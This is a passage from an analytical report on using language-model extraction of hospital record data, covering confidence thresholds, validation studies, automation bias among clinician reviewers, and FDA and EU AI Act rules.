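| Blood thinner, for a treatment decision | 500 | 0.998 |

With a single threshold of 0.95, the hospital would waste time reviewing smoking entries that score between 0.80 and 0.95. It would also accept a blood thinner entry scored 0.96, even though the expected harm is equivalent to the effort of 20 reviews and one review would have settled the matter. Reviews also vary in effort, since a reviewer may find smoking status in one sentence but need several reports to confirm a cancer stage. If a review takes twice the usual effort, the threshold drops from 0.98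 to 0.96 for an error that is worth 50 ordinary reviews to avoid.

Some thresholds are too high to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of accepted blood-thinner entries are wrong, a hospital would need a labelled sample of nearly 1,500 such entries with no errors. Until it has one, reviewing every entry in that field is safer.

A hospital may also accept a fact for one purpose and later use it for another. For example, it might accept a smoking entry at 0.80 for a registry, and a doctor might then use that entry to decide whether the patient needs a lung scan. The hospital could store the score and review status with each fact so that later users can apply their own threshold. Otherwise it has to set the threshold for the most demanding use it expects.

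### Decisions that need many facts

Many decisions depend on several extractions at once. If a decision needs 20 fields, each 98% correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

About a third of patients would have at least one wrong field. For 95% of patients to have all 20 fields correct, each field would have to be correct 99.74% of the time (0.95^(1/20)).

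The 67% can change a great deal if errors in different fields are dependent. If no patient had more than one error, 40% of patients would have one (20 × 2%) and 60% would have a fully correct set. If all the errors fell on the same 2% of patients, 98% would have a fully correct set. The average is 0.4 errors per patient in every case. Real errors often cluster, as they did in GPT-5's output on personal data. When they do, fewer patients have errors but each of those patients has more, so a reviewer who finds one wrong field has good reason to check the rest.

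The effect of these errors also depends on how the decision combines the facts. Suppose a trial has 20 entry criteria, each extracted with 98% accuracy, and a program selects only patients who appear to meet all of them. An eligible patient is selected only if all 20 extractions are correct, so the program misses 33% of eligible patients. A patient who fails exactly one criterion is selected only if that extraction is wrong and the other 19 are right, which happens about 1.4% of the time. Among 50 eligible patients and 950 who each fail one criterion, the program would select about 33 of the eligible patients and 13 of the others, so more than a quarter of those selected would be ineligible. In practice, many ineligible patients fail several criteria, which makes them less likely to be selected.

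Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, points out that a date wrong by only a few days can put events in the wrong order, for example by making a treatment seem to have started before the diagnosis. Cohen is an oncologist at Flatiron Health, an American company that supplies data from cancer patients' records to researchers and drug companies.

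### Judging data by their purpose

Flatiron addresses this problem by testing whether a finished dataset suits a particular use. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's VALID framework, which has three kinds of check. First, people compare single fields with expert readings of the same records. Second, automatic checks look for contradictions and implausible values. Third, analysts repeat a study with the extracted data and compare the result with one from human-read data or an outside source.

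Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset*, applied VALID to extractions from the records of 373,524 American patients with prostate cancer:

| Check | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single fields, in test sets of 349 to 500 patients | F1 of the language model against that of human experts | 2.10 points lower for first diagnosis and its date, 2.11 for spread of the cancer and its date, 0.52 for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment |
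| Plausibility | Share of patients with more than one course of drug treatment while their metastatic cancer still responded to hormone treatment | 3.3 points higher in the extracted data |
| Repeated study: hormone-blocking drugs as first treatment for resistant metastatic cancer | Median survival, extracted against human-read data | 25.3 months (95% confidence interval 24.9 to 25.8) against 24.4 (23.7 to 25.1) |
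| Repeated study: PARP inhibitors, another kind of cancer drug, as second treatment | Median survival, extracted against human-read data | 15.8 months (13.9 to 17.2) against 15.9 (14.5 to 17.8) |

The conference abstract gives the single-field results as gaps in F1 between the model and human readers, but doesn't give the F1 scores themselves. A gap of 2.10 points could mean roughly 97 against 99 or 80 against 82, which would have very different consequences for anyone using an individual patient's data.

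Hankinson (2026) calls the survival results "clinically interchangeable" in *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research*, an article on Flatiron's website. This fits the PARP inhibitor figures, but the results for hormone-blocking drugs match less closely. If the two groups were separate samples, the 0.9-month difference would be statistically significant (P ≈ 0.03). This test is only rough because the groups may share patients, and the difference could come from which patients each dataset includes. A difference this small may not matter for many studies, but it could matter for one looking for a small benefit from a new drug.

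*Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model (LLM)-/Machine Learning (ML)-Extracted* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, November 2026) compared extracted data on 13,901 patients in Britain with the national cancer registry. One-year survival for stage IV cancer was 85.4% in the extracted data and 84.3% in the registry. The share of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis was 18.6% in the extracted data and 16.4% in the registry. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the patients. The registry is still a more independent test than Flatiron's own human-read data, because Flatiron's readers and its model work from the same kind of records and can both repeat a doctor's mistake.

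There is a strong case for judging data by its purpose, because a confidence threshold can distort a dataset even when every accepted fact is correct. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are very ill, and 60% of them survive a year, compared with 90% of the rest. Overall survival is 75%. The sicker patients have longer and more confusing notes, so the pipeline drops 30% of them for low confidence but only 5% of the others. Survival among the remaining patients is 77%. Comparing the dataset with a registry might reveal this bias, but checking the accepted facts would not.

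VALID provides better evidence for research on groups than for individual treatment, because a study can be repeated successfully even when some patients' records are wrong. If an extractor assigns the wrong drug to 5% of patients and their survival happens to be typical, median survival hardly changes, but a doctor who opened one of those records would find a false treatment history. Flatiron also has an interest in the outcome. Its employees carried out both prostate studies, and Flatiron Health (2026) describes the framework as a basis for its customers' confidence. The company is an affiliate of the Roche Group, which makes cancer drugs.

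### Differences between patient groups

A score that is calibrated for patients as a whole can be overconfident for some of them. In this invented example, 1,000 extractions have a score of 0.98, and an undetected error again costs 50 reviews:

| | Extractions | Correct | Cost if accepted | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with standard notes | 900 | 887 | 650 | 900 |
| Patients with unusual notes | 100 | 93 | 350 | 100 |
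| All patients | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Overall, exactly 98% of extractions are correct, so the hospital has no reason to prefer either acceptance or review. For patients with unusual notes, acceptance costs more than three times as much as review. These might be people who moved between hospitals, spoke through an interpreter or have a rare disease. If the hospital reviewed only these patients' extractions, the total cost would fall from 1,000 units to 750.

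Sicker patients can be more likely to have errors in their records, even when the extractor is equally accurate on everyone's notes, because they have more facts to extract. If each fact has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a patient with 10 extracted facts has an 82% chance of a fully correct record, compared with 30% for a patient with 60.

Estevez and colleagues recommend splitting accuracy figures by demographic group, and Cohen acknowledges that accuracy may differ between groups of patients. Neither prostate cancer abstract reports figures by age, ethnicity or other demographic group. Such figures require many more labels. To show an error rate below 5% in each of 20 fields for each of four groups, a hospital would need at least 4,720 labels (59 for each combination of field and group). It could begin with the fields where errors are most harmful.

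### What clinicians do when they see a score

The cost rule assumes that reviewers always find the right answer. If they catch only a share r of the errors, review is worth less, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − c / (r × L)

If reviewers catch half of the errors (r = 0.5) and a missed error counts as much as 50 reviews, the threshold for accepting an extraction unread falls from 0.98 to 0.96. Reviewing the 100 extractions that were only 94% correct would then total 250 units, 100 for the reviews and 150 for the three errors that remain, compared with 300 for accepting them unread. Experiments on diagnosis and treatment suggest that displaying a score can affect r.

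*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In it, 259 American clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician treated three patients without help and then six with an AI model. The model scored each disease from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant the disease was likely. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either all the scores or a version that hid the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect filter, this version also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden.

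These are the results for the predictions that the filter would hide:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores made clinicians' decisions worse, which suggests that clinicians relied on the scores too much. Hiding the scores brought unneeded treatments back to the normal rate but left missed treatments as common as before. Some participants may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have thought more about the diseases whose scores they could see. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the researchers did not test this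 difference statistically. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison with the AI cases.

The result suggests that leaving doubtful extracted fields blank is dangerous. If the pipeline withholds "pneumonia: present" because of a low score, a doctor may read the empty field as "no pneumonia". A label such as "not yet checked", with a link to the report, might prevent this, but the experiment did not test such a label.

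*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested how clinicians responded to displayed confidence. Its 28 American participants, mostly radiologists, judged breast ultrasound images with an AI model that was 81% accurate. They first saw only the model's diagnosis, and later its confidence as well, with 90% or above classed as high. When confidence was low, participants trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. When it was high, their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than when they saw no confidence figure (p = 0.020).

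The researchers attribute the drop to overreliance, but the evidence is weak. All participants went through the stages in the same order. The researchers also write in the abstract that high confidence substantially raised trust, but the increase in the results was not significant (p = 0.169). The accuracy figures may contain a mistake too, because the drop of 8.7 points at low confidence has a p value of 0.675, which would make that estimate about 30 times less precise than the one for high confidence. The evidence for extra caution at low confidence is stronger.

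How an AI system presents its work may matter as much as its score. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 with a non-agentic one. Physicians trusted wrong outputs at similar rates, 23.9% with the agentic version and 27.4% with the non-agentic one, but they distrusted correct outputs at rates of 4.6% and 52.9%. The agentic design seems to have made physicians more willing to accept correct answers without making them much better at spotting wrong ones.

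Some of the concern about overreliance may come from unrealistic experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found overreliance and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four of the others used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find overreliance under those conditions found much weaker effects. Clinical reviewers who check extractions all day are experts on a familiar task, so they may be less easily swayed than the experiments with online workers suggest. However, they may grow careless if nearly every extraction they see is correct.

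A hospital can test its own reviewers for automation bias, or overreliance on a machine's suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathology images, participants made one estimate alone and another with AI advice. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if a participant was right alone and then wrong after seeing incorrect advice. A hospital could similarly have reviewers fill in a sample of fields from the notes before they see the pipeline's values and scores. It could also compare reviewers who see the scores with reviewers who see only the extraction and its source passage.

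### Effects on patients

The experiments by Jabbour, Rezaeian and their colleagues used written cases and stored images, so no patient's care depended on the answers. The extraction studies from Flatiron and Veterans Affairs did not measure effects on care either, although the Veterans Affairs team did predict later clinic visits.

Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 study of this kind, which followed patient outcomes at several sites after hospitals introduced TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis. In a comparable trial for extraction, researchers could randomly assign wards to automatic acceptance or full review, then count wrong prescriptions, missed follow-up appointments and hours of staff time. The results would also provide real values for L and c, which hospitals now have to guess.

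### FDA guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software escapes this. It must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or the text of a radiology report.
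3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

These conditions concern recommendations, so they affect an extraction pipeline mainly when its facts feed into one.

The guidance is not binding, and its advice on independent review does not set a minimum accuracy or call for a numerical confidence score. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling list the required inputs and their necessary quality, describe how well the software performed in testing, and identify any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also alert the user to missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. In one of FDA's examples, software uses data from the patient's record to suggest treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any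 expected information was missing.

Such alerts would miss a plausible but wrong extraction. If the record contains "pneumonia: present", a doctor could follow the software's reasoning and still not notice that the radiologist wrote "cannot be excluded". Showing the source sentence beside each extracted fact would make independent review much more useful.

The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency warns of two kinds of automation bias: following wrong advice, and failing to act because no prompt appeared. The missed treatments in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues resemble the second kind. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is also a device.

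### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently. It sets no figure, but in the instructions for use, developers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Neither article requires a confidence score for each output.

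*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the law, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The article does not generally require a person to check every output, so it would not by itself rule out automatic acceptance of facts that score above a threshold.

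These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws. Cooley, another law firm, names medical devices among those products.

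Whether an extraction pipeline counts as high-risk will depend largely on its purpose. Under the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software intended only to assist users or make a service more efficient does not perform a safety function. A pipeline that fills a research registry would probably not be high-risk, but one that supplies drug doses for treatment could be, especially if it is a regulated medical device. The Commission may also limit the Act's duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

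The amendment also widens the legal basis for checking AI systems for bias. Developers and users may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, though Orrick notes that the change does not oblige anyone to look for it. A hospital that wants to compare extraction errors between ethnic groups would also have to consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would be enough, restrict access to the ethnicity data, and delete them promptly.
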